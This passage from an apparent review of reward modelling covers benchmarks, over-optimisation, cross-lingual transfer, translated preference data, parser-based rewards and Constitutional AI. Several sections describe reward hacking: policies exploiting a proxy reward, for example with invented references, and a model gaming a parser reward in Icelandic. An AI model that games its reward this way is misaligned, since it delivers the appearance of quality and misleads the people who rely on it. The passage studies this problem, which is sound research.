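Neither margins nor connectivity alone explains the results. SHP had the smallest margins but did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which had lower connectivity. UltraFeedback's own training pairs did better than SHP because they had larger margins, despite their lower connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to the datasets' emphasis on safety. That explanation fits PKU-SafeRLHF better, since nearly three-quarters of HH-RLHF's comparisons concern helpfulness.

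Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, and PKU-SafeRLHF did about as well as HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model, not with people. Still, connectivity is useful in a domain without labels because a developer can estimate it from the responses compared in the training data and those in the test, before anyone in the new domain has judged an answer.

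### Prompts that nobody has used before

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on prompts that developers were unlikely to have trained on. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from WildChat users, and the team checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. A separate group of questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers and test whether the reward model strongly favours one of them.

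Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best one averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Much of the drop could come from the format rather than from unfamiliar prompts. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the good answer above three bad ones only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) if its errors were independent. A better sign that familiarity had raised the earlier scores is that results on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They took this as a hint that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

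Malik and colleagues also tested the reward models in practice. When 113 of them each picked the best of 16 answers to standard test questions, their RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. The scores were less reliable at predicting the results of training, which the researchers tested by using 17 reward models to train an early version of Tülu 3 with PPO. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided that they matched the policy's set-up. Results fell significantly when the reward model was trained on Skywork's prompts and the policy on Tülu 3's. They fell further when the reward model and the policy started from different language models, and some of the benchmark's top scorers then helped little.

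Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than reuse the model itself. This advice is hard to follow in a domain without curated data, because the main part of the recipe is a preference dataset.

### Robots that fail with rising scores

Robot recordings show what happens when nearly all the training examples are successes. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for more recordings of bad robot behaviour, tested three reward models that watch a video and score the robot's progress:

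- ReWind learned from successful recordings and artificially altered copies of them. Its target score for each frame of a successful recording was simply the fraction of the video that had passed.
- GVL asks GPT-5 to analyse the frames and score them.
- Dopamine is a model for images and text that its developers trained further on automatically generated progress labels.

RoboArena is a project in which several laboratories run robots on the same kinds of task and human evaluators score each attempt from 0 to 100. On picking up and placing objects, the reward models ordered 72–77% of pairs of attempts as the evaluators did. On tasks that required a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, the figure was 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

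In one video from the researchers' own laboratory, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models still gave high scores. In another, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them from a cup onto a plate, and the scores from ReWind and GVL kept rising during the spill. In a recording of a success, elapsed time, the movement of the cup and the quality of the work all increase together, and it takes a recording of a spill to separate them. A reward model can therefore learn any of the three from recordings of successes.

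Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failures before asking it to score new attempts. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failure raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. But the examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment does not show that failures from one task, such as spilled nuts, would help a reward model judge failures in another, such as a dropped hammer.

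Tian and colleagues argue against blaming the reward models' errors on forces that the videos don't show, since the human evaluators judged these attempts without feeling any forces. This is a good argument for the failures in their test, but it doesn't cover failures that people also miss.

### Too much optimisation

Even a reward model that was accurate at the start of training becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from up to 90,000 of those labels, and the policy was then trained to raise the proxy's score. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could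 check whether the policy was really improving.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy's score went on rising. In the simplest method, called best-of-n, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score then followed

gold score = d (α − β d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score climbs to 1.25 at d = 2.5, returns to zero at d = 5 and goes negative after that. For reinforcement learning the last d becomes log d, which makes the fall more gradual. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then successfully used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

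Gao and colleagues think this fall happens mainly because the policy starts producing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on, as in the example of length. Random errors in the proxy would not normally cause it. If the proxy's score were the true score plus ordinary noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the true score on average, only more slowly than the proxy suggested.

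Larger proxies and more data both delayed the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which is discouraging for domains where each label is expensive. Increasing the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though this result may depend on the training settings. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so it leaves out the error added when real annotators' labels differ from what people want.

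The problem also affects methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4 to judge the results. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for length changed the balance between drift and quality, but it did not stop quality from declining and may have made the decline worse.

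The most recent addition concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can improve:

largest possible gain = σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is how far the policy may drift (the KL divergence), σ is how much the true quality of responses varies, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more drift adds to the risk of over-optimisation without raising the limit. More data raises the limit slowly, by only about 38% when M goes from 1,000 to a million with p = 1.

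To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew very slowly with M, much as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of M fit the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), but the logarithm itself fit nearly as well (0.990), so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

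Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, which would be lower in a new domain. With 300,000 comparisons, cutting p from 1 to 0.0001 reduces the useful amount of drift from about 13 to about 4. This is only an illustration, because their experiments varied M and not p. But it suggests that developers who reuse a reward model in a new domain should let the policy drift much less than they would in the original one.

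### The same answers under another standard

*RMGAP* tests whether a reward model can choose the answer that suits a particular request, whereas most benchmarks assume that one answer is better for everybody. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 questions that varied in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer, such as a request for a definition of armed robbery for a workshop, and two paraphrases of each prompt. Each answer is therefore the right choice for only one of the four requests. A reward model that ignored the request and always preferred the same answer would judge 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best of the four answers 25% of the time.

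Among the 24 reward models tested on the benchmark, the highest scores were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on picking the best of four answers, so the best models do respond to the request, but far from reliably. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scored highest on pairs, picked the best of four 49.2% of the time, compared with an average of 78.4% on RewardBench 2, where most questions also have four options. The model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a request only 58% of the time.

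RMGAP is easier than many real cases where the standard changes, because its requests state the preference openly. A question about a family dispute, for example, would not usually state the community's norms. However, models wrote both the requests and the answers, and people checked a random 20% of the questions, so real users might accept some of the choices counted as wrong.

### What accuracy on held-out pairs can show

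Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, a part of the preference dataset that they keep out of training. One might argue that if the reward model is accurate on held-out pairs, developers can trust it in a new domain. That conclusion requires four assumptions:

- The labels on the held-out pairs follow the new domain's standard.
- The held-out prompts resemble the prompts in the new domain.
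- The held-out responses resemble those that the policy will write during training.
- A high average accuracy is enough.

The labels are a weak point because the same annotators usually judge both the training pairs and the held-out pairs. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, and a reward model that copied this habit would have scored better on their held-out pairs.

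A random split puts similar prompts in both the training and test sets. Developers can estimate more realistically how a reward model will perform on an unfamiliar subject if they hold out, for example, every medical question and train on everything else. The model may still do worse on another unfamiliar subject.

Differences between the responses and the training data matter most once optimisation begins. Suppose that one answer in 100 contains a trick, such as an invented reference, that gets a very high score. Only about 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the trick hardly affects held-out accuracy. But if the policy writes 100 answers and the highest-scoring one is chosen, that answer contains the trick 63% of the time. With 1,000 answers, the chosen one almost certainly contains it. Reinforcement learning has an even more direct effect because it makes the trick more common.

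Average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one type of case. If 2% of the test pairs depend on recognizing an unsafe dose, a reward model could get all of them wrong and still score 98%.

These objections concern which pairs are used to measure held-out accuracy. The measure is good evidence when the pairs come from the new domain, the current policy wrote the responses, people who understand the domain's standard judged them, and the developer separately examines the errors that would do the most harm. However, developers reuse a reward model from another domain to avoid collecting such pairs.

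### When pretraining fills the gap

One argument for using a reward model outside the domain of its preference data is that it starts from a language model pretrained on text about medicine, law and most other subjects. On this view, pretraining supplies knowledge of the subject, and the preference data only has to bring out the model's existing concept of a good answer.

Two studies suggest that a reward model's accuracy depends partly on the language model it is built on. Pukdee and colleagues trained only the final layer of their reward models, using 10,000 pairs, and the models trained without any UltraFeedback comparisons still ordered 74–78% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. Malik and colleagues found that, for mathematics, the choice of starting model mattered far more than the choice of preference data. Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics,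 beat 70-billion-parameter reward models built on Llama and Tülu 3.

The reply is weaker when the starting model doesn't apply what it knows to the case it is judging. GPT-5 had probably learned about spills, since videos and descriptions of accidents are common on the web, but GVL still failed to give them lower scores. A larger model also doesn't necessarily follow a new standard better. On RMGAP, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 did no better than the best 8-billion-parameter reward model, and its rankings stayed the same across paraphrases only 16% of the time. Part of the problem was that the larger model had to rank all four answers at once.

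The evidence therefore supports relying on pretraining when the new domain shares a familiar standard such as correctness, the starting model is already good at the subject, and the policy does not move far. The support is much weaker when people want different things from equally competent answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one answer met a particular user's criteria and the other was designed to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, although the rejected ones scored slightly lower.

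Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the reward models Ma and colleagues tested, chose correctly 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. In the main test, the models saw the question and the answers but not the user's history. Ma and colleagues think the models beat chance because personal criteria partly overlap with what most people like. Adding the raw history did not solve the problem, and it made standard reward models less accurate because they had never learned to use it.

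## Languages without preference data

A reward model can misjudge answers in another language even when the standard for a safe answer carries over from English, as much of it does in Bodo. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated the question "Can you teach me to hotwire cars?", a safe answer and an unsafe answer from English into Hindi and Bodo. An open reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one).

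The Bradley-Terry formula converts this gap of 1.19 into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.19), or about 0.23. The reward model therefore predicted that a person would choose the safe answer only about 23% of the time. Training a policy on such scores would push it towards explaining how to hot-wire a car.

The reward model's result on the car question fits a wider pattern. On 700 translated safety pairs in each of four Indian languages, the same model chose correctly 54% of the time in Bodo, 48% in Manipuri, 44% in Santali and 63% in Odia. Random guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95 out of 100 tests of this size. The Bodo result is therefore at the edge of the range expected from chance, and the Santali result is below it.

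### The case for transfer

Two studies from 2024 had reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They tested cross-lingual transfer, which means training a reward model on preferences in one language and using it in another. The idea is that a multilingual base model already connects texts with the same meaning in different languages, so a reward model that recognises a good summary in English should also recognise one in Spanish.

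In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They then used each reward model to train summarization policies in the other five languages, for 30 combinations. They repeated the experiment with OpenAssistant conversations in English, Spanish and Russian. Two large models compared each policy's outputs from before and after this training. Self-described native or advanced speakers did the same for some combinations, and in the best case they preferred the trained policy's outputs more than 70% of the time.

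A reward model from another language sometimes produced a better policy than one from the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a Spanish reward model may have learned to give higher scores to particular Spanish words, which a Spanish policy can exploit by using them more often. An English reward model may do the same with English words, but a Spanish policy rarely writes those. They found that word counts predicted a reward model's scores slightly better in its own language (R² of 0.65) than in others (0.63), which fits this explanation, but the difference is very small.

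One study compared transferring a reward model from another language with translating the ratings and training a new reward model in the target language. Models aligned by transfer won 58.8% of comparisons against the original policy, and those aligned with translated ratings won 57.5%. Transfer was only slightly better in quality, but it requires less training because one reward model can serve many languages. English was usually a good source language. Similarity between languages did not predict which pairs would work well, and with reinforcement learning, English summaries improved most with a Vietnamese reward model.

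Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion with newer base models. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version and tested the models on translations of RewardBench. The English reward models beat the target-language ones by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points on average and chose correctly on 83–89% of the safety pairs. The main exception was ordinary chat in Chinese, where the English reward models did 11 to 14 points worse.

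Hong and colleagues think English works best because training on it changes the base model's internal representations the least. However, only the English data was original. The other four versions were machine translations, which may have changed the representations more whatever the language. The experiment therefore shows that English pairs beat translated copies of those pairs, which is useful when translation is the only alternative, but not that they beat judgements by Korean or Italian speakers.

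### Why the studies disagree

By contrast, Ghosal and colleagues cite M-RewardBench, a 2024 multilingual benchmark by Gureja and colleagues, as evidence that reward models still perform differently in English and other languages. Ghosal's group also reports results in Bodo and Santali that are worse than any in the two transfer studies.

The choice of test languages accounts for part of this disagreement. Spanish, Russian and Chinese are common in the text from which multilingual models learn, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only relatively well-resourced languages. A base model that has seen very little Bodo has little understanding to transfer. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a low-resource language, so the label can mislead. Ghosal and colleagues class Hindi as high-resource and use it to help with Bodo, while an NVIDIA study of translation, described below,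 treats Hindi as low-resource.

The studies also define success differently. Wu's team tested whether a policy improved at all, which even a mediocre reward model can achieve. Their Vietnamese reward model was hardly more accurate on Vietnamese summaries than a rule that always gave the most common label, but using it still improved the policy. M-RewardBench and *RELIC* test how well the reward model itself judges. By that measure, even Hong's results show gaps between languages. ArmoRM, an existing English reward model, scored 90.4% on the original RewardBench, 80.1% on the Spanish translation and 69.6% on the Chinese one. The Chinese score can be cited as evidence for transfer because it is far above chance, or against it because it is more than 20 points below the English score.

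A translation program produced the Bodo test pairs. Ghosal and colleagues report a manual review but do not say whether Bodo speakers carried it out, so some of the reward model's errors may come from poor translation. Poor translation cannot explain all of the errors, because a method described below raised accuracy on the same pairs. The translations must therefore preserve some of the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

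All the reward models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Researchers are still working on transfer. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method, CroCo, in which a reward model trained on English preferences ranks a policy's own answers in many languages. CroCo's gains depended on the answers coming from the policy itself.

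### Translating the pairs

The obvious alternative to transfer is to translate English preference pairs and keep their labels. A label stays valid only if the translation preserves the quality of both answers. For example, if the better answer contains a working Python program and the translation software turns the command "print" into a Hindi word, the program stops working, and the worse answer is now labeled as better.

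Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, tested a way around this problem at NVIDIA. They had Llama 3.1 405B translate the prose in prompts and answers into Hindi and leave code, web addresses, formulas and tables unchanged. The model translated each prompt or answer as a whole, whereas conventional software often works line by line and loses the connections between sentences. A second language model graded each translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the researchers kept only those with full marks. They also checked whether each translated answer still suited its translated prompt. About half the data remained after filtering.

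Language models tend to refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers used a safety classifier to pick out these samples, about 5% of the total, and sent them to Google's ordinary translation service. Without this step, the Hindi data would have lost many of the examples that teach a model to refuse.

The researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, already pretrained on Hindi, on 200,000 English examples and different amounts of translated Hindi data. Adding 20,000 Hindi examples raised accuracy on Hindi mathematics problems from 30.1% to 38.7%. At every amount tested up to 100,000 filtered examples, selective translation beat Google's translation on all four Hindi tests.

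Paul and colleagues conclude that selective translation consistently does better, but their later results do not bear this out. With 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples, Google's translations gave better results on three of the four tests. After both the fine-tuning and a round of DPO on translated preference pairs, neither method was ahead overall:

| Hindi test after DPO | Selective, filtered | Google, filtered | Selective, unfiltered | Google, unfiltered |
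| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions (1–5) | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.39 | 4.24 |
| Mathematics (% correct) | 43.44 | 43.44 | 44.28 | 43.59 |
| Following instructions (% correct) | 55.51 | 55.67 | 57.10 | 58.84 |
| Conversation (1–10) | 4.97 | 4.62 | 4.51 | 5.01 |

Hindi specialists wrote or corrected many of the test questions, but GPT-4o graded the open questions and conversations, and another language model graded fluency. The translated preference pairs always came with English ones, so the experiment also does not show what each contributed.

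### Examples from related languages

The method in *RELIC* leaves the reward model unchanged and gives it examples from a better-resourced language before it scores an answer. For Bodo, these might be Hindi questions with answers marked as good or bad. The main difficulty is finding useful examples. Choosing the ones most similar to the new answer sometimes lowered accuracy, as in Santali, where it fell from 61.0% to 54.7% on a translation of HH-RLHF.

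Ghosal and colleagues therefore trained a small search model, called a retriever, to choose examples by their effect on the score:

1. They started with 1,000 answers in the target language, each marked good or bad, and 5,000 in each of the related languages. The answers do not have to come in pairs.
2. For each answer in the target language, the retriever found 25 good and 25 bad examples in a related language, which can be combined in 625 ways.
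3. The reward model scored the target-language answer after seeing each combination. The best combination was the one that gave a good answer its highest score, or a bad answer its lowest.
4. The retriever learned to select combinations like the best one.

The table gives accuracy on the translated safety pairs for the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. The middle column shows results for an earlier method that trains the retriever to find relevant examples.

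| Language | No examples | Trained for relevance | *RELIC* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodo | 54.3% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
| Manipuri | 47.9% | 54.2% | 62.8% |
| Santali | 43.8% | 46.7% | 67.9% |
| Odia | 62.5% | 71.7% | 77.7% |

These are large gains for a reward model whose weights never change, but it still ranks more than a third of the safety pairs in Bodo incorrectly. The source of the gains is also uncertain. The retriever learns to select examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones, so it may itself learn to tell good answers from bad and influence the scores through its selection. In that case, much of the gain would come from the 1,000 labelled target-language answers, and a fair comparison would train a simple classifier on the same labels.

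The researchers obtained those 1,000 answers by translating English datasets, so the labels reflect the judgements behind the English data. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not use it to train a policy.

### Learning from 100 pairs

When a project can afford a few labels in the target language, it can prepare the model in advance to learn quickly from them. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, do this with meta-learning, a way of training a model to adapt to new tasks, where each language counts as one task. They look for starting weights w that minimise

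average over languages of L( w − α ∇L(w) )

L is the preference loss for one language, from either a reward model or DPO, and α is the size of a training step. The expression inside the brackets is the model after one training step on some pairs from that language, and the outer L measures how well this adapted model does on other pairs from the same language. The initial weights therefore don't have to be good in any language, as long as a single step makes them good. If α is 0, the formula becomes ordinary joint training on all the languages, which the researchers used for comparison.

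With 100 preference pairs from the target language, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the alternatives. The choice of other languages used to prepare the model hardly mattered. When French was the target, Romanian, Catalan, Italian and Spanish worked no better than Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. This suggests the method could also help languages with no well-resourced relative.

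Meta-learning seems to account for only part of the benefit. The results below show how often a model with 270 million parameters, given 4,000 pairs from the target language, beat its untrained version.

| Target language | Target pairs only | Joint training first | Meta-learning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 56.2% | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| Catalan | 61.4% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| Romanian | 71.4% | 84.5% | 87.0% |

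Most of the improvement came simply from including preferences in other languages. Meta-learning had a clearer advantage over joint training when there were only 100 pairs and the target came from a different language family. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 40,000 target pairs, joint training did better in all three languages.

Lin and colleagues simulated scarcity by withholding from the policy most of their main dataset, which has more than 40,000 preference pairs per language. But the reward models that scored the results were trained on the full dataset. A project with only 100 pairs in total could not train such a reward model. No native speakers checked the answers.

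### Fluent answers from a clumsy judge

A model can give correct and safe answers that sound like translations, a style linguists call translationese. Models pick it up by learning from translated answers. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) avoided it in Norwegian by never training the model on a translated answer.

They began with a model that had already learned Norwegian from a large amount of text. A short round of training on 1,000 English conversations taught it to respond to requests. After that it learned only from its own Norwegian answers, which are known as on-policy data. For each translated prompt it wrote eight answers, and a judge model, Mistral Nemo, graded each one for overall quality with the help of an English reference answer. The training signal for an answer with grade r was

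(r − average grade of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight grades

If the grades average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer graded 9 gets a signal of +1.5 and becomes more likely, while one graded 3 gets −1.5 and becomes less likely.

Mistral Nemo writes poor Norwegian, but as the judge it only has to understand the answers well enough to compare them. The policy is never trained on the judge's writing. Samuel and colleagues tested whether a judge's own fluency matters by trying eight different judges. The judges' writing scored from 39 to 84 out of 100 on an automatic measure of fluency, while the policies trained with them all scored between 92 and 94.

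The researchers hired five native speakers to compare the models' answers to 100 prompts. The speakers found the on-policy model more fluent than one fine-tuned on translated answers, with a win rate of 67.5% when ties count as half. They rated the two models as equal in about a third of these comparisons. The on-policy model's win rate against the judge's own answers was 91.8%.

This is strong evidence about fluency, but the native speakers did not assess whether the answers were correct, safe or helpful. The baseline model was trained to imitate translated answers, so the experiment also doesn't show how the method compares with training on translated preference pairs. The method needs a base model that already writes the language well, and training one requires a lot of text. Norwegian, with about 5 million speakers, has several such models, but many languages with more speakers have none.

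### A parser as the judge

Grammar can be checked by a program in some languages that have no preference data. A parser analyses how the words of a sentence fit together, and some parsers reject a sentence with the wrong case or verb ending. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues used this to create preference pairs in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. Their method, SAGA, gives a model the first few words of a sentence, lets it write 8 or 16 continuations and scores each one. For Danish and Norwegian the score is

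R = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m)

where c is the share of sentences that parse properly, d measures how developed their structure is, and m measures the variety of words. A text with no valid sentence gets −1. The highest-scoring continuation becomes the preferred response and a clearly lower one becomes the rejected response. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

Suppose two continuations both have d = 0.6 and m = 0.9, but every sentence in the first parses and only half of those in the second do. They score 0.93 and about 0.81. In the first round of Danish training, SAGA discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15, because a small parser error could reverse their order, so it would drop this pair.

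A model can learn to score well with one parser without improving its grammar, so the researchers also tested it with a second parser trained on different data. They then recruited native speakers to choose between texts the model wrote before and after training.

| Language | Accepted by the training parser | Accepted by the second parser | Native speakers who preferred SAGA, ignoring ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
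| Danish | 69.0% → 96.9% | 86.0% → 99.0% | 69% |
| Icelandic | 70.4% → 88.7% | 75.8% → 80.3% | 80% |
| Norwegian | 66.5% → 94.5% | 89.0% → 97.5% | 52% |

(The Danish figures come from different stages: four rounds of training for the first parser and two for the second.)

Ties were common. With ties included, Danish speakers chose SAGA's text in 45% of judgements and Icelandic speakers in 64%. The Icelandic speakers also rated its fluency about half a point higher on a five-point scale but saw almost no change in grammar, even though the parser rewarded grammar. The Norwegian speakers judged a different model from the one in the parser tests, and its grammar was already close to perfect before SAGA. This result, like the Norwegian experiment on fluency, suggests that much of a model's command of a language comes from pretraining on enough native text.

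In Icelandic, the second parser showed that the model had learned to exploit the reward under one rival method, which kept sampling and scoring new text during training. The first parser's acceptance rate rose from 70.4% to 82.7%, while the second parser's fell from 75.8% to 71.8%. Language models were a less reliable check. On the same 25 Icelandic pairs, excluding ties, Claude Fable 5 chose SAGA's text in 83% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 54%.

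SAGA needs no new preference labels, but its parsers depend on sentences that linguists annotated by hand over decades. It also teaches only grammar, which is one part of good writing. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues report that it lowered reading comprehension in Icelandic, and a parser would not penalize harmful instructions, such as how to hot-wire a car, if they were grammatical.

### What translated data can carry

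Fluency, safety and local norms place different demands on the data, and the studies tested them very unevenly.

| Approach | What it needs in the target language | Who or what checked the result | What the check covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer (Wu and colleagues) | Example answers and a base model that knows the language | Speakers for some language pairs, models for all | General quality |
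| Selective translation (Paul and colleagues) | A good translation model | Mostly models and programs | General ability, fluency |
| Retrieved examples (Ghosal and colleagues) | 1,000 labelled answers | Labels from translated datasets | Safety, helpfulness |
| Meta-learning (Lin and colleagues) | 100 preference pairs | Reward models | General quality |
| On-policy training (Samuel and colleagues) | A fluent base model and a judge that understands the language | Five native speakers | Fluency |
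| Parser reward (Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues) | A parser | A second parser and native speakers | Grammar, fluency |

Translated data is most useful for safety and correctness, where the English label usually still applies if the translation keeps the meaning. Hong's results on safety pairs support this for four well-resourced languages. But the test pairs were also translated, so they leave out local scams and insults. In Bodo and Santali, the reward models tested so far do poorly even on translated safety examples.

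Training on translated answers can make a model less fluent. When Samuel and colleagues translated the 1,000 conversations from the first step into Norwegian, the final model's fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0, even though all its later training used its own answers. Translated prompts are less of a risk because the model doesn't learn to write them. For the same reason, it may be better to use translated preference pairs to train a reward model than to train the policy on them with DPO, since DPO teaches the policy directly from the translated answers. None of these studies compared the two methods directly.

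Local norms are the hardest to carry over, because a translated label is still the judgement of someone who read the English. Hindi, for example, has several words for "you", which differ in respect and familiarity, while English has one. The translator has to choose a word for both answers, and the label cannot show whether the choice was right, because the annotator never saw it. A native speaker would notice at once if an answer addressed an elderly stranger too casually.

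Wu and colleagues expect transfer to work less well on questions that depend on culture, but neither they nor the other researchers tested this. Fluency checks would not reveal such failures, since an answer can be grammatical and still rude. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues warn that their parsers, which enforce a standard language, may penalise dialects. To find out what a community considers polite or acceptable, a developer has to ask its members, for example by collecting votes on answers, as compar:IA does in France.

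## Written criteria in place of preference labels

SAGA's parser can score a Danish sentence that nobody has read, because linguists have already defined what makes a sentence valid. Developers can do the same for other qualities. They write down what makes an answer good, and a program or a judge model (a language model that grades answers in place of a person) applies those criteria to every answer the policy produces.

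Some criteria are exact enough for a program to check. Others are general principles, such as "choose the less harmful answer", which a judge model has to apply. A developer can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. With written criteria, people don't have to label pairs of answers, but they still have to decide what the criteria should be.

### Checks that a program can run

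A verifiable reward is a reward that a program computes, for example by running code against unit tests or by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer. In the simplest case,

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the known answer, and 0 if it does not

The policy can then attempt a problem thousands of times without anyone reading its work. But someone has to supply the known answer or the tests, and the program checks only what these cover. In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a model earns the same reward for a correct answer whether or not its reasoning was sound.

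Verifiable rewards suit mathematics, code and exam questions, but many requests in other domains have no single right answer. Even in medicine, where exams have answer keys, two very different replies could both be good advice for a patient who asks whether a new headache is serious.

### General principles and a judge model

When no program can check an answer, a developer can give a judge model a principle and ask which of two answers follows it better. In 2022, *Constitutional AI* used this approach to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Anthropic's researchers wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and trained the assistant in two stages:

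1. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harm. When a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its own answer and rewrite it, and the new version advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this several times, picking a principle at random each time, and trained a new model on the final versions.
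2. The new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chose between them according to a principle. These choices became preference pairs for a reward model, and the rest of the training followed ordinary RLHF.

People still supplied the principles, the harmful prompts, a few worked examples and all the helpfulness labels. The reward model learned from these labels and from harmlessness labels that a model generated.

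Anthropic first checked whether language models could make such judgements. On 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harm, large models did better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. They were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to assistants trained with human labels for harm. However, the researchers had told these crowdworkers to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The workers who produced the earlier labels had often rewarded evasive answers. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of using a model as the judge from the effect of giving it a better standard.

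Anyone can also read a written constitution of ten principles and object to one, which is not possible when the standard has to be worked out from tens of thousands of labels. This would help a community that wants advice to follow its own norms. Anthropic's researchers admitted they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group should revise them and adapt them to where people would use the model. Even an agreed principle has to be interpreted, and a judge model told to choose the more respectful answer will apply whatever idea of respect it learned in training, which may not be the community's.

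*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper, compared human and model labels under otherwise equal conditions, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers took existing preference datasets and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the pairs again. The label was the probability that the model gave to each answer. Models tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results.

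They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels, used each to train a much smaller policy, and had people rank the results.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| Direct scoring preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

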